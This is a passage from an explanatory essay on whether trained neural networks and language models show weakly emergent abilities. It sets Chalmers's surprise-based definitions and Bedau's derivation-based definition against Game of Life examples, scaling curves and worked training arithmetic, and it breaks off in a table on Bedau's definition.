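# Do trained neural networks show weakly emergent capabilities? Designers' expectations and the dispute over sudden gains

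## Neural networks, training and the word emergence

An artificial neural network is a computer program that acquires a skill from examples. Engineers specify a simple kind of unit, a way of connecting many copies of it, and a procedure that adjusts the connections to reduce errors in the output, but they write no instructions for the skill itself. Large networks now translate, write computer code and answer examination questions, and researchers often call such abilities emergent. Some researchers mean that nobody would have expected the ability from such simple ingredients, while others mean that small networks lack the ability and large ones suddenly have it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in an explainer that confusion about the word has hampered discussion among journalists, researchers and members of Congress.

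### Units, weights and training

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero. For example, if a unit with weights 0.5 and −0.4 and a bias of 0.1 receives the inputs 1 and 2, the total is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the unit outputs 0. If the second weight were −0.1 instead, the total would be 0.4, and the unit would output 0.4.

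Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function expresses the gap between the actual and desired outputs as a single number, and a method called gradient descent lowers that number in small steps. At each step, the program calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For example, the unit above outputs 0.4. If the desired output is 1 and the loss is the squared difference, the loss is 0.36. The slope of the loss with respect to the second weight is 2 × (0.4 − 1) × 2 = −2.4, so raising that weight lowers the loss. A step of 0.05 times the slope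 takes the weight from −0.1 to 0.02. The output rises to 0.64 and the loss falls to about 0.13.

Real training adjusts all the weights at each step, and an algorithm called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. Otherwise, it uses the same kind of arithmetic, repeated over billions of weights and very many examples.

### Language models and their size

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth.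 The pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text. To generate text, the program picks a probable next token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

Most language models use a design called the transformer. Its layers repeatedly update a list of numbers for each token by mixing in information from other tokens, weighted according to the context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the numbers for "it" can come to carry information about "class".

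Millière and Buckner describe two stages in making a chatbot. In pretraining, the network learns to predict tokens across a corpus that often contains trillions of words. In posttraining, engineers train it further on selected prompts and responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, to produce particular behaviour such as following instructions. Most of the dispute about emergence concerns abilities that seem to arise from pretraining, even though its only objective is to lower the loss.

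A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, the weights and biases. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Operations per second, by contrast, measure a machine's speed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Parameter count and training compute usually rise together. But Chinchilla, a model from 2022, has a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher and used similar training compute, so it is smaller only by parameter count.

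A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or performance to model size, data or compute. In its simplest form it is a power law,

L = a · C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the loss by about 0.89. On logarithmic axes the formula gives a straight line, and extending the line gives a forecast for a model that nobody has trained yet. Such curves have held for the pretraining loss across more than seven orders of magnitude, by the account of Wei and colleagues.

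A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for instance, combines 57 tests on subjects including mathematics, history and law. A score means little without the score that guessing would earn, which is 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to zero on an addition test that credits only fully correct answers. The loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and very few of those tokens involve adding three-digit numbers, so a smooth law for the loss does not by itself yield a law for the addition score. According to CSET, loss improves smoothly with scale, while performance on individual tasks is choppier.

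### What designers write and what training produces

The code that people write for a language model can be very short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 200 lines that trains a small language model and generates text from it, with no outside software libraries. In *microgpt*, Karpathy lists what the file contains: a dataset of documents, a routine that splits text into tokens, a routine that computes the slopes, a network design like that of GPT-2 (GPT-3's predecessor), an update rule, and the two loops that run training and text generation. A comment at the top of the file reads, "Everything else is just efficiency." *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes the comment with admiration but allows that it may be an oversimplification to find the core of current AI in 200 lines. The claim is oversimplified in at least two ways, since the list includes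 no posttraining and a small model trained on a small dataset does not write working software. The file does show that people need to specify very little of a language model's behaviour.

Training produces a long list of numbers, called parameters. Nobody enters the fact that apples grow on trees or the rule that the verb "bring" needs an object, to take two examples from CSET. A trained model may handle both correctly, but the only record of them is spread across parameters that look random on inspection. Developers then find out what the model can do by testing it.

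The training data fall between these two categories. Designers choose the text, but they did not write most of it and have read almost none of it. It already contains a great deal of grammar, arithmetic and chess. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers can often trace an ability back to the data after the fact, which makes it less mysterious than it first looked. It therefore helps to separate the low-level rules from the data and random seed that the rules operate on. The rules, which designers specify directly, are the units, their connections, the training objective and the update rule. The seed is the number that fixes the starting weights and the order in which the data arrive.

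### Emergence in the Game of Life

Philosophers use "emergence" in a strong sense and a weak one, and the weak sense has two versions. A high-level fact is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the low-level facts, even in principle. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) defines surprise-based weak emergence, which covers high-level facts that are deducible in principle but unexpected given the low-level principles. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) introduces derivation-based weak emergence, which covers high-level states that one can derive from the low-level dynamics only by simulating those dynamics step by step.

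Both writers illustrate their definitions with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours. At each step a dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live, and a live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Here is what the rule does to one arrangement of five live cells, the glider:

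```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

At step 4 the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. On an otherwise empty grid, it will keep moving diagonally forever. The rule has no term for motion or objects, so someone who knew only the rule might well not expect a travelling object, which is enough for surprise-based weak emergence. The glider is not strongly emergent, because its motion follows from the rule and the starting cells, as anyone can check by hand.

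Whether a glider is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense depends on which fact about it is in question. Simulating a lone glider for four steps is enough to predict its whole future. But when live cells are scattered at random on a grid, the only way in general to find out whether a glider will soon form is to run the rule. Of two random starts that Bedau shows, one forms a glider by step 26 and the other has formed none by step 115. So a single pattern can satisfy the surprise-based definition while only some facts about it satisfy the derivation-based one.

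Little of what follows concerns strong emergence. A neural network computes every output by arithmetic on its inputs and parameters, so CSET sets the strong notion aside for such systems.

### Emergence as a jump with scale

Machine-learning papers often use "emergence" in a sense neither philosopher intended. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They look for a scale jump, in which performance stays near chance in smaller models and rises well above it past some size or amount of training compute. Berti and colleagues find in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), that this definition is the most used in the academic literature on language models.

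Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that some papers instead call an ability emergent merely because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. They object both to this usage and to treating sudden gains as emergence. They argue that emergence, in the study of complex systems, requires that a new and more compact description of the system become available, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of individual molecules, but need not be abrupt.

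"Suddenly" needs as much care as "emergent", because a gain can look sudden along three different horizontal axes.

One way to plot a capability is against model size or training compute. Each point is then a separate, finished model, and the axis is normally logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. Krakauer and colleagues repeat figures from the Berti survey for three-digit addition, in which accuracy was 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. On a logarithmic axis the curve steepens sharply, from about 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in size to about 64. On an ordinary axis it flattens, from 1 point per added billion parameters to less than half a point. The figures also include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so they cannot show how the score changed between those sizes. A logarithmic axis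 is reasonable when developers enlarge their models by multiples, but whether a gain looks sudden then depends partly on that choice.

A plot can instead follow one network through training, with the number of update steps on the horizontal axis. Abrupt learning is a sharp improvement within a short stretch of one run. It can occur without a scale jump, for instance if models of every size make the same leap before their training ends. It could also produce a scale jump if all the runs stop at the same step, after the large models have made the leap but before the small ones have.

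The last axis along which gains can look sudden is calendar time. The public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised many people, including researchers, and McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, recalls that language models suddenly seemed able to do things that some had thought a decade away. McKenzie, a physicist, compares the moment to a phase transition and credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison rigorous. This conflates calendar time with model size. Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes, whereas the surprise over ChatGPT depended on when a company chose to release it, on its posttraining and on how many people could try it. Gains can also appear over time without any change to the model, when someone thinks of a better way to prompt it. CSET notes that asking a model to reason step by step can make it much better at mathematical tasks without further training.

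The evidence on trained networks therefore has to answer three questions separately:

1. Was the behaviour unexpected, and to whom, given what they knew?
2. Could anyone have derived it from the low-level rules, the data and the random seed without in effect carrying out the training?
3. Did it appear abruptly, and along which axis?

Whether a behavior is surprising, whether it is hard to derive, and whether it appears suddenly are separate questions. The glider's motion in Conway's Game of Life surprises people who know only the rule, but anyone can derive it by working through four steps with a pencil, and it involves no jump. A developer who correctly forecast, from small models, the size at which a large one would begin to pass an addition test might see scores rise very steeply without being surprised.

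## Conceptual arguments: surprise relative to what the designer specified

Whether a network's behaviour was unexpected depends on whose expectations are considered, and on what that person knew and wanted. Chalmers (1990) worked through this difficulty in *Thoughts on emergence*, a message he wrote as a graduate student to an internet discussion group on the philosophy of AI. He tested six definitions of emergence on examples that included the small neural networks of the time. Twelve years later he appended the message to the paper that defines surprise-based weak emergence.

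### Six definitions and the examples that test them

Chalmers thought four cases were core examples of emergence: the patterns in the Game of Life, the intelligent-looking behaviour of connectionist networks (neural networks built from simple threshold units), the intelligence that evolution produced, and an operating system that starts to overload when about 35 people are using it. He took the operating system example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. A useful definition should cover these cases without being so broad that it covers almost everything else.

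Definition 1 covers only properties that nobody could deduce from low-level properties, so it is close to strong emergence. The definition fails because all four cases can be deduced in principle, though Chalmers leaves consciousness aside as a possible exception.

Under Definition 2, a property is emergent if the whole system has it and none of the parts do. Chalmers rejects this with the example of an XOR gate, a circuit with two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. An engineer can build one from simpler gates that check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if the first is true and the second is false. No component computes XOR, so XOR would be emergent under this definition, as would the properties of a filing cabinet or a deck of cards.

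Versions of definition 2 still appear in discussions of neural networks. In Max Planck Law's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024), Daria Kim argues that a network's capacity to make predictions is weakly emergent because a single artificial neuron lacks it, as a single brick lacks the shelter that a building provides, and because interactions among the network's elements fully determine that capacity. Kim notes that outputs often surprise developers, but the argument does not depend on their surprise. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Havlík similarly calls cat recognition emergent because the ability belongs to the whole model and to no single neuron or layer, a reason that could also apply to the deck of cards. Havlík's second and stronger argument, that nobody can deduce such abilities from the activity of individual neurons, is instead a claim about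 derivation.

Under Definition 3, an emergent property can be deduced from the low level but not reduced to it. Learning and memory are plausible examples, since a universe without protons or electrons might still contain creatures that learn. Chalmers thinks this definition identifies an interesting class of properties, though not the one he wants to define. The term "reduction" is almost as vague as "emergence", and it is unclear how gliders or the overloaded operating system would fit the definition.

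Definition 4 brings in the observer by defining emergent properties as interesting, non-obvious consequences of low-level properties. This excludes the XOR gate, because anyone who knows the components can see what it will do. But it seems to include a program in COBOL, an old programming language for business software. What a payroll program computes is interesting to the employees and far from obvious to someone looking at the circuits. Chalmers finds it unsatisfactory to call this emergent. He attributes all the complexity to the programmer, who organised simple circuits in a complicated way.

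Definition 5 therefore requires complex, interesting behaviour to result from simple mechanisms that are also combined in simple ways. This excludes the COBOL program but includes the Game of Life, connectionist networks and evolution, all of which give what Chalmers calls a "something for nothing" feeling. It also excludes the operating system, which is a complicated piece of engineering, even though nobody wrote the number 35 into it.

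To recover that case, Chalmers offers definition 6, under which emergence occurs when someone designs a system on certain principles and interesting properties arise that were not among the designer's goals. He favours a combination of definitions 5 and 6, with 5 as the core and 6 as the more general notion. He doubts that any single definition is final, and suggests that the uses of the word share a family resemblance.

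The table applies the six definitions to one property of each of four systems.

| Definition | COBOL payroll program: computing pay | Game of Life: gliders | Small connectionist network: classifying new patterns | Large language model: three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not deducible, even in principle | No | No | No | No |
| 2. A property that no part has | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
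| 3. Deducible but not reducible | Arguably, as many kinds of circuit can run it | Unclear | Arguably, as many sets of weights can do it | Arguably, as many sets of weights can do it |
| 4. Interesting and non-obvious | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Simple mechanisms, simply combined | No | Yes | Yes | Yes for the low-level rules; disputed if the data count too |
| 6. Outside the designer's goals | No | Yes | Depends on whether a hope is a goal | Depends on whose goal |

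The language-model column and the entries marked "arguably" extend Chalmers's definitions to cases he did not discuss. Definitions 1, 2 and 4 each classify every system the same way, so they don't distinguish a payroll program from a neural network. Definitions 5 and 6 do, but whether a language model meets them depends on what counts as part of the design and what counts as a goal. If the training data count as part of the design, then the design is a simple learning rule applied to trillions of words, which is arguably not a simple combination of simple things.

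### Aims and expectations

Chalmers concludes from these examples that emergence is "a psychological property". Whether something counts as emergent depends partly on how interesting an observer finds it and partly on how hard it is for that observer to deduce. Simplicity and complexity are psychological too, at least for now. He considers replacing them with a mathematical measure, the length of the shortest program that generates an object, but suspects this would be simplistic.

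He accepts this, so he doesn't mind relying on goals. Evolution has no designer, but people can easily think of it as if it had one, and an apparent goal is enough for a psychological definition.

Neural networks pose a problem for definition 6, however. Chalmers notes that people design connectionist networks only at a low level but hope that complex high-level properties will emerge. If a hope counts as a goal, the hoped-for behaviour is not emergent under definition 6, even though connectionist networks are one of his core examples. Definition 5 would then not be a special case of definition 6, though he says it is. The two definitions are consistent only if "goals" means what the designer specified in building the system, not the reason for building it.

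Someone who buys a lottery ticket aims to win without expecting to, and a driver expects the tyres to wear out without aiming at it. Definition 6 is about aims, whereas the surprise-based definition that Chalmers gave in 2002 is about expectations and mentions neither a designer nor a goal. Chalmers kept this definition in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006) and, in the wording that Closer To Truth quotes, added that the phenomenon must arise from the low-level domain. The addition is sensible, because otherwise the result of a football match, which nobody would expect from the rules of the Game of Life, would be weakly emergent relative to them.

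Engineers who trained networks to translate were aiming at translation, but the units and the update rule may not have given anyone a reason to expect it. Krakauer and colleagues observe that people rarely describe engineered systems as emergent, because someone designed or trained them to produce a target behaviour. They contrast this with quartz, which turns pressure into voltage although it was neither designed nor selected to do so. This is a good argument that translation fails definition 6, but it doesn't bear on whether translation was unexpected in the 2002 sense. Havlík describes modern AI as "creation without understanding" but concedes that building such models was a deliberate effort. These claims are compatible, because people can succeed at what they were trying to do without knowing why it worked.

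### The design, observation and surprise test

A more procedural approach came from artificial life, a field in which researchers build lifelike systems from software, robots or chemicals. They were calling so many results emergent that the word was becoming controversial. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test for when a result deserves the label. They modelled it on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which also relies on a human judge instead of a definition.

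The test involves a designer and an observer, who may be the same person, and it has three conditions:

1. **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language, L1.
2. **Observation.** The observer knows the design fully, but describes the behaviour of the whole running system in another language, L2.
3. **Surprise.** The causal link between the interactions in L1 and the behaviour in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

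One example is Langton's ant, which moves about a grid of black and white cells. On a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left, and on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right. Then it moves forward one cell and repeats. L1 is the language of single moves. Over tens of thousands of moves, observers see the ant build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely in one direction, which is described in L2. Ronald and colleagues judge that the highway still surprises an observer who knows the rules completely, so it passes their test for emergence.

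A wall-following robot fails the surprise test. Its controller combines two simpler behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles. The roboticist Luc Steels had called the wall-following emergent because no part of the controller senses the robot's distance from the wall or uses it as a category. Ronald and colleagues agree that the robot's design and its behaviour are described in different languages, but they find no surprise, since anyone who knows about the two simpler behaviours can easily work out what they will do together. Like Chalmers's XOR gate, the robot does something that none of its parts does, and the reason is obvious.

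Ronald and colleagues argue that a moment's surprise is not enough to establish emergence, because people are easily surprised. They set no minimum duration, but judge the surprise by how much effort the observer needs to work out how the rules produce the behaviour and so reconcile the two descriptions. A chat program may likewise seem intelligent for a few minutes, until its user thinks about what sort of conversation is taking place.

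Their example of a lapsed case is flocking. In a simulation from 1987, each bird follows three rules, which are to avoid crowding its neighbours, steer towards their average heading, and move towards their average position. The resulting flock parts around an obstacle and then rejoins. Ronald and colleagues say that this was a clear case of emergence when it was new, but that one could argue it no longer passes, because the technique has become common in computer graphics. They conclude that the diagnosis of emergence depends on the sophistication of the observer.

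That conclusion conflates two ways of losing one's surprise. Someone can work out why the three rules make a flock part around a pillar, or can simply have seen it happen many times. Only working it out makes it easier to get from L1 to L2, but the reason they give, widespread use, suggests familiarity instead.

### Neural networks and unsurprising surprise

Ronald and Sipper later applied the test to neural networks that sort inputs into classes, such as programs that read handwriting. They judged these networks emergent because the observer knows the units, connections and weights but still marvels that the network classifies patterns it was not trained on. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (2000), they say that the observer cannot fully explain this behaviour. In *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001), they add that the observer cannot predict it "without exact computation",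 which moves their notion closer to derivation-based weak emergence.

Ronald and Sipper distinguish three degrees of surprise to explain how behaviour can be surprising even when it is exactly what the engineer wanted. Conventional engineering aims for "unsurprise". If a mail cart follows a line painted on the office floor, its designer can tell from the geometry where it will go. Engineers who use neural networks have to accept "unsurprising surprise": they expect the system to work, within limits, but can't fully explain why it does. Ronald and Sipper compare this to planning your own surprise birthday party. The third degree, "surprising surprise", is being completely taken aback.

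Ronald and Sipper illustrate the difference with an invented story. An engineer trains a network to recognise the faces of known troublemakers at the entrance to a city hall. It recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory, but only 2.3 per cent on its first day at the entrance. The engineer eventually traces the failure to a change in the lighting, but cannot explain it in terms of units and weights, and can only retrain the network on site. Even before the failure, Ronald and Sipper say, such networks leave their designer "surprised every time you think about them hard".

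The practical advice is sound whatever one thinks of the word "emergence". Engineers trust conventional products because they rest on a theory whose limits are known. No such theory exists for neural networks, so a company should treat a diagnosis of emergence as a reason to review its testing stringently before launch. Ronald and Sipper also expect such products to become easier to design over the years, as engineers gain experience and the process becomes routine.

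The verdict is a weaker answer to whether a network's abilities were unexpected given what its designers specified, because Ronald and Sipper include the weights in the design language, and no engineer chooses the weights. They describe the surprise of someone who inspects the finished network and can't see why its weights make it recognise a handwritten 7. Someone surprised relative to the low-level rules would know only those rules and be unsure whether training would produce a network that reads digits at all. By 2001, products based on neural networks were already reading printed characters, so an engineer could confidently have expected the result while still finding the weights opaque.

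### Whose goal counts

Two days after his first message, Chalmers replied to a reader who thought intelligence must count as emergent in evolution because natural selection has to wait for random mutations to supply it. Chalmers answered that this depends on the goal one ascribes to evolution, and that at least three choices are reasonable. If the goal is for genes to replicate, intelligence is emergent. It is also emergent if the goal is for organisms to survive and reproduce, since it is only a means to that end. But if the goal is to produce organisms that are strong, fast or intelligent, intelligence is not emergent, because it is itself a goal. None of these goals actually exists in nature, and Chalmers regards all three as valid ways of thinking about evolution.

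The same argument can be applied to arithmetic in a language model, though Chalmers does not do so himself. This case differs from his because a language model has real designers with real goals, although there are several sets of them.

Suppose first that the goal is to predict the next token. Addition is then emergent, because the training objective doesn't specify it. A model may need to add to predict what follows "347 + 285 =", but a skill can be useful for reaching a goal without being part of that goal. Chalmers likewise counts intelligence as emergent relative to survival, even though animals may need intelligence to survive.

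Addition can also contribute very little to the goal. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum, and each answer is a single token. A model that gives equal probability to a thousand possible answers has a loss of 6.9 on those tokens, while a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. Learning to add therefore lowers the average loss by about 0.000007, which a designer who cared only about the loss would hardly notice.

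Now suppose that the goal is what the developers were hoping for, a model with general ability. If general ability means competence at most of what educated people can do, it includes addition, so addition is not emergent. The case is much less clear if the developers only hoped that the model would be good at many things, without saying which. They could hardly be surprised that it had some abilities, but they might well be surprised by any particular one. This resembles unsurprising surprise and Chalmers's remark about connectionist networks, whose builders hope for complex properties without specifying them. Definition 6 cannot settle such a case unless someone writes down what the hope covers before seeing the results.

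The third possible goal is specific. A team might decide that its next model should score 90 per cent on a test of three-digit addition, and choose its training data accordingly. Addition is then a target, like the intelligence of animals on Chalmers's third reading of evolution, so it is not emergent under definition 6. Some facts about the model's arithmetic could still be emergent. If the model handled sums of up to eleven digits but failed on longer ones, and nobody had chosen that limit, the limit would be emergent for the same reason as the operating system's 35.

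Two companies could therefore own models with identical weights, yet addition could be emergent in only one of them because the other company had aimed at it. This isn't absurd for a psychological property, but "addition is emergent in this model" is incomplete until we know whose goals are meant, much as "the station is on the left" is incomplete until we know which way the speaker is facing. We also need to know when the goal was set, because a company that notices an unplanned ability in one model may make it a target for the next, and someone writing afterwards can easily present it as the plan all along.

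The 2002 definition avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to goals. All three developers above might have had the same expectations, or none, about what the low-level rules would produce. But expectations, like goals, have to belong to somebody.

### The objection that surprise is subjective and fades

If emergence depends on surprise, then flocking stopped being emergent when animators got used to it, although the program had not changed. An expert and a beginner could also disagree about whether an ability is emergent without either being wrong about the network. Many people who study complex systems find these consequences unacceptable. Krakauer and colleagues say that in science the term has a more rigorous basis than whether a human observer finds a capacity unexpected. Havlík wants to define emergence by how information changes inside the network, and thinks the debates about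 scoring and prompting overlook those changes.

A defender can reply that surprise is relative without being arbitrary, provided that one says who the observer is and what that observer knows. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, had already proposed a definition in terms of detection and complexity that makes the observer's role explicit. One simple way to make the reply exact is to use the same formula as for the loss of a language model:

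surprise = −ln P(behaviour | information),

where P is the probability that the observer gives to the behaviour on the basis of the stated information. Suppose that a programmer in 1987 knew the three steering rules and gave lifelike flocking a 1 per cent chance. The surprise is 4.6. A student today who has watched many such simulations might give it 99 per cent, for a surprise of 0.01. These numbers are invented, but they show that the two observers do not contradict each other. The student's familiarity doesn't alter what the programmer had reason to expect in 1987. What fades is the surprise of a community that keeps learning, and a claim about a stated observer at a stated time doesn't fade with it.

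Wei and colleagues already do something like this when they say that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This specifies both the forecaster's information (the smaller models' scores) and the method (extrapolation). Another forecaster with the same scores and a better method might not be surprised.

The reply works, but it has drawbacks. One is that it must specify how much effort the observer can make. Someone who knew the rules, the data and the random seed, and who could calculate without limit, would work out the trained network and be surprised by nothing, while someone who knew the rules but made no effort might be surprised by almost anything. An interesting claim needs an observer between these extremes, such as a competent researcher with a month to think and no permission to train a large model. Whether anyone could reach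 the result by a shorter route than training is a question about derivation, which surprise alone can't answer.

Another drawback is that real people's expectations are hard to recover once the result is known, when it seems obvious or everyone claims to have foreseen it. Ronald and colleagues suggest that authors who define emergence as a departure from an observer's model should document their expectations before they run the system. Researchers have since collected forecasts of language-model performance in this way. However, forecasts cover only the questions that someone thought to ask, and CSET notes that nobody can predict a capability that nobody thought to measure. If nobody considered an ability, there may be no probability to put into the formula. Such an ability was unexpected, but nobody had judged it unlikely. The difference matters because failing to think of something is weaker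 evidence about the low-level rules than considering it carefully and dismissing it.

Someone who wants emergence to be a fact about the network alone is asking a different question and would need a different definition, because this one depends on what the designer specified.

### Is every ability of a network emergent?

CSET's explainer makes the much broader claim that every ability and internal property of a neural network is emergent, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm. If this is right, a model's grammar, addition, chess and mistakes would all be emergent, regardless of what anyone expected.

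The premise is largely true, setting aside the choice of data and the goals of posttraining. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the explainer's own account of emergence, which is that a whole system's behavior is difficult to determine by observing its parts. Something nobody designed can still be easy to determine. Consider a network with one unit, one weight, no bias and no nonlinear function, trained on the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Gradient descent moves the weight to 2, and the network can then double any number, including numbers outside the training data. Its designer specified the structure and the algorithm but never entered the weight, so by CSET's reasoning, doubling is an emergent ability. Yet anyone who saw the data would expect it, and could find the weight by dividing 2 by 1.

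A defender could fairly answer that CSET meant large networks, where nobody can do the division. But then the surprise comes from the difficulty that size and complexity create, and it is an open question whether every ability of a large network is equally hard to foresee. Almost anyone who knew the objective and the data would correctly expect a language model trained on English text to learn that "the" is a common word.

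The broad usage still distinguishes between ways of building things. CSET contrasts neural networks with cars, whose designers can explain how the parts work together, and with conventional software, where programmers break a problem into pieces and usually regard emergent behaviour as a bug. A reader who assumes that somebody programmed a chatbot to write poetry will learn something from being told that its abilities are emergent in this sense. But because the term applies to every ability of a network, it cannot separate the abilities that developers should have foreseen from those they could not, and it gives no reason to worry about one more than another. CSET partly concedes this when it says that examples of emergence are so common that the term often has limited usefulness.

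Some narrower uses of "emergent" pick out particular abilities. One requires a sudden jump with scale, which excludes abilities that improve steadily with size. Another requires that the ability surprise a stated observer. A third approach looks inside the network. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* proposes asking, where evidence allows, whether a small circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether a description of the circuit makes the individual weights unnecessary for predicting it. This would give Krakauer, Havlík and others who dislike the reliance on observers much of what they want. But it can't replace the question about surprise, because an ability could pass all three checks even if developers had forecast it years ahead and trained the model specifically to have it.

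## Conceptual arguments: whether the behaviour can be derived without running the system

Under Bedau's definition, a behaviour is weakly emergent if there is no shorter way to derive it from the low-level rules than running them. Whether a behaviour meets this definition does not depend on what any observer knows or expects. For a neural network, "running" could mean using the trained network to turn an input into an output, or repeating the training that produced its weights. A behaviour could be weakly emergent in one of these senses but not the other.

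### The definition

Bedau starts with a system made of parts. Each part has a microstate, such as being live or dead, and a rule called the microdynamic determines how the microstates change. The system as a whole has macrostates, which consist entirely of microstates. Anything else that affects the outcome is an external condition. The only external condition of a closed, deterministic system is its starting state. In an open system, the external conditions include whatever enters or leaves, and in a system with random elements they include every chance event.

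A macrostate is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the microdynamic and the external conditions "but only by simulation". Simulating a system means applying the microdynamic to its starting state, then to each resulting state, up to the time in question.

Bedau's main example is a pattern in the Game of Life called the R pentomino:

```
.##
##.
.#.
```

Some patterns grow forever by sending out an endless stream of gliders. As far as anyone knows, Bedau says, the only way to find out whether this pattern's number of live cells will grow forever is to run the rule and watch. The pattern settles down after 1,103 steps, and apart from the gliders it has thrown off, the remains fit in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau counts this limit on its growth as a weakly emergent macrostate.

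With a different rule, the same five cells are easy to predict. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau describes a rule called Spreading Life, under which a dead cell becomes live if it has at least one live neighbour, and live cells never die. Under this rule, the R pentomino grows into a square with four cells missing near its corners, and the number of live cells after t steps is

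(2t + 3)² − 4.

At step 0 the formula gives 5, and at step 1,103 it gives 4,879,677. This is a shortcut, a derivation that reaches the macrostate without going through the steps in between. Bedau concludes that Spreading Life has no weakly emergent behaviour.

Following the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues, Bedau treats it as a useful sign of weak emergence when the work needed to determine a system's behaviour grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one looks. Simulating 2,000 steps takes about twice as much work as simulating 1,000, whereas a formula that gives the state at any step directly takes about the same work for either.

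Bedau calls the modal terms in the definition "metaphysical, not epistemological". "Can be derived" and "only" refer to the derivations that exist, whether or not anyone has found them or could carry them out. If no shortcut exists, a calculator of unlimited speed would still have to go through all 1,103 steps, even if it finished in an instant. If someone found a shortcut tomorrow, the limit on the R pentomino's growth would turn out never to have been weakly emergent. Surprise is irrelevant to the definition, because someone who has watched the pattern settle a hundred times will expect it to settle again without having found a shorter derivation.

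### Showing that no shortcut exists

When a definition depends on which derivations exist, it can be very hard to tell whether it applies. Bedau admits he knows of no proof that finding the R pentomino's fate requires simulation, and that there may not be one. He still thinks an unproved claim of weak emergence can have substantial empirical support. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, are more doubtful. They note that it's hard to say precisely when something is impossible to derive, because it may be that nobody has derived it yet.

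Bedau cites a proof that no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern in the Game of Life whether it will ever stabilise. This follows because patterns in the game can act as a general-purpose computer, and no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether it will ever halt. The proof rules out a single method that works for all patterns, but it doesn't show that any particular pattern lacks a shortcut. It also doesn't apply to questions about a fixed number of steps, such as whether a glider will form within 100 steps, because running the rule for that many steps always answers them.

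A way to derive a system's behaviour without running it is easy to overlook. For example, in a rule that Bedau calls 2-2 Life, a cell is live at the next step if exactly two of its neighbours are live now. Most starting patterns spread chaotically. Bedau says that we know this only from observation, and that nobody can derive from the rule whether a pattern will grow indefinitely.

Suppose, however, that the starting pattern is two live cells side by side. In the empty row above them, only the two cells directly overhead have exactly two live neighbours, since the cells on either side of those have one. At the next step, that row therefore contains exactly two live cells, side by side, with only empty rows above. The same is true at every later step, so the top edge of the pattern moves up one row per step forever. This shows, without a simulation, that the pattern will never die out or stop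 spreading, although it doesn't give the number of live cells, which is how Bedau measures growth. The absence of a known shortcut is therefore fairly weak evidence that none exists, especially if few people have looked.

### A trained network with one input

The parts of the definition apply to networks as follows.

| Part of the definition | Game of Life | Trained network with one input | Training run |
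|---|---|---|---|
| Microstates | Which cells are live | The outputs of the units | The weights and biases |
| Microdynamic | The rule for live and dead cells | The arithmetic in each layer | The update rule, applied to this network and objective |
| External conditions | The starting pattern | The input and the trained parameters | The starting weights, and the data in order |
| Example of a macrostate | Growth stops | The output for "347 + 285 =" is "632" | The final model can add three-digit numbers |
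| Length of the simulation | Unlimited | A fixed number of layers | The number of update steps |

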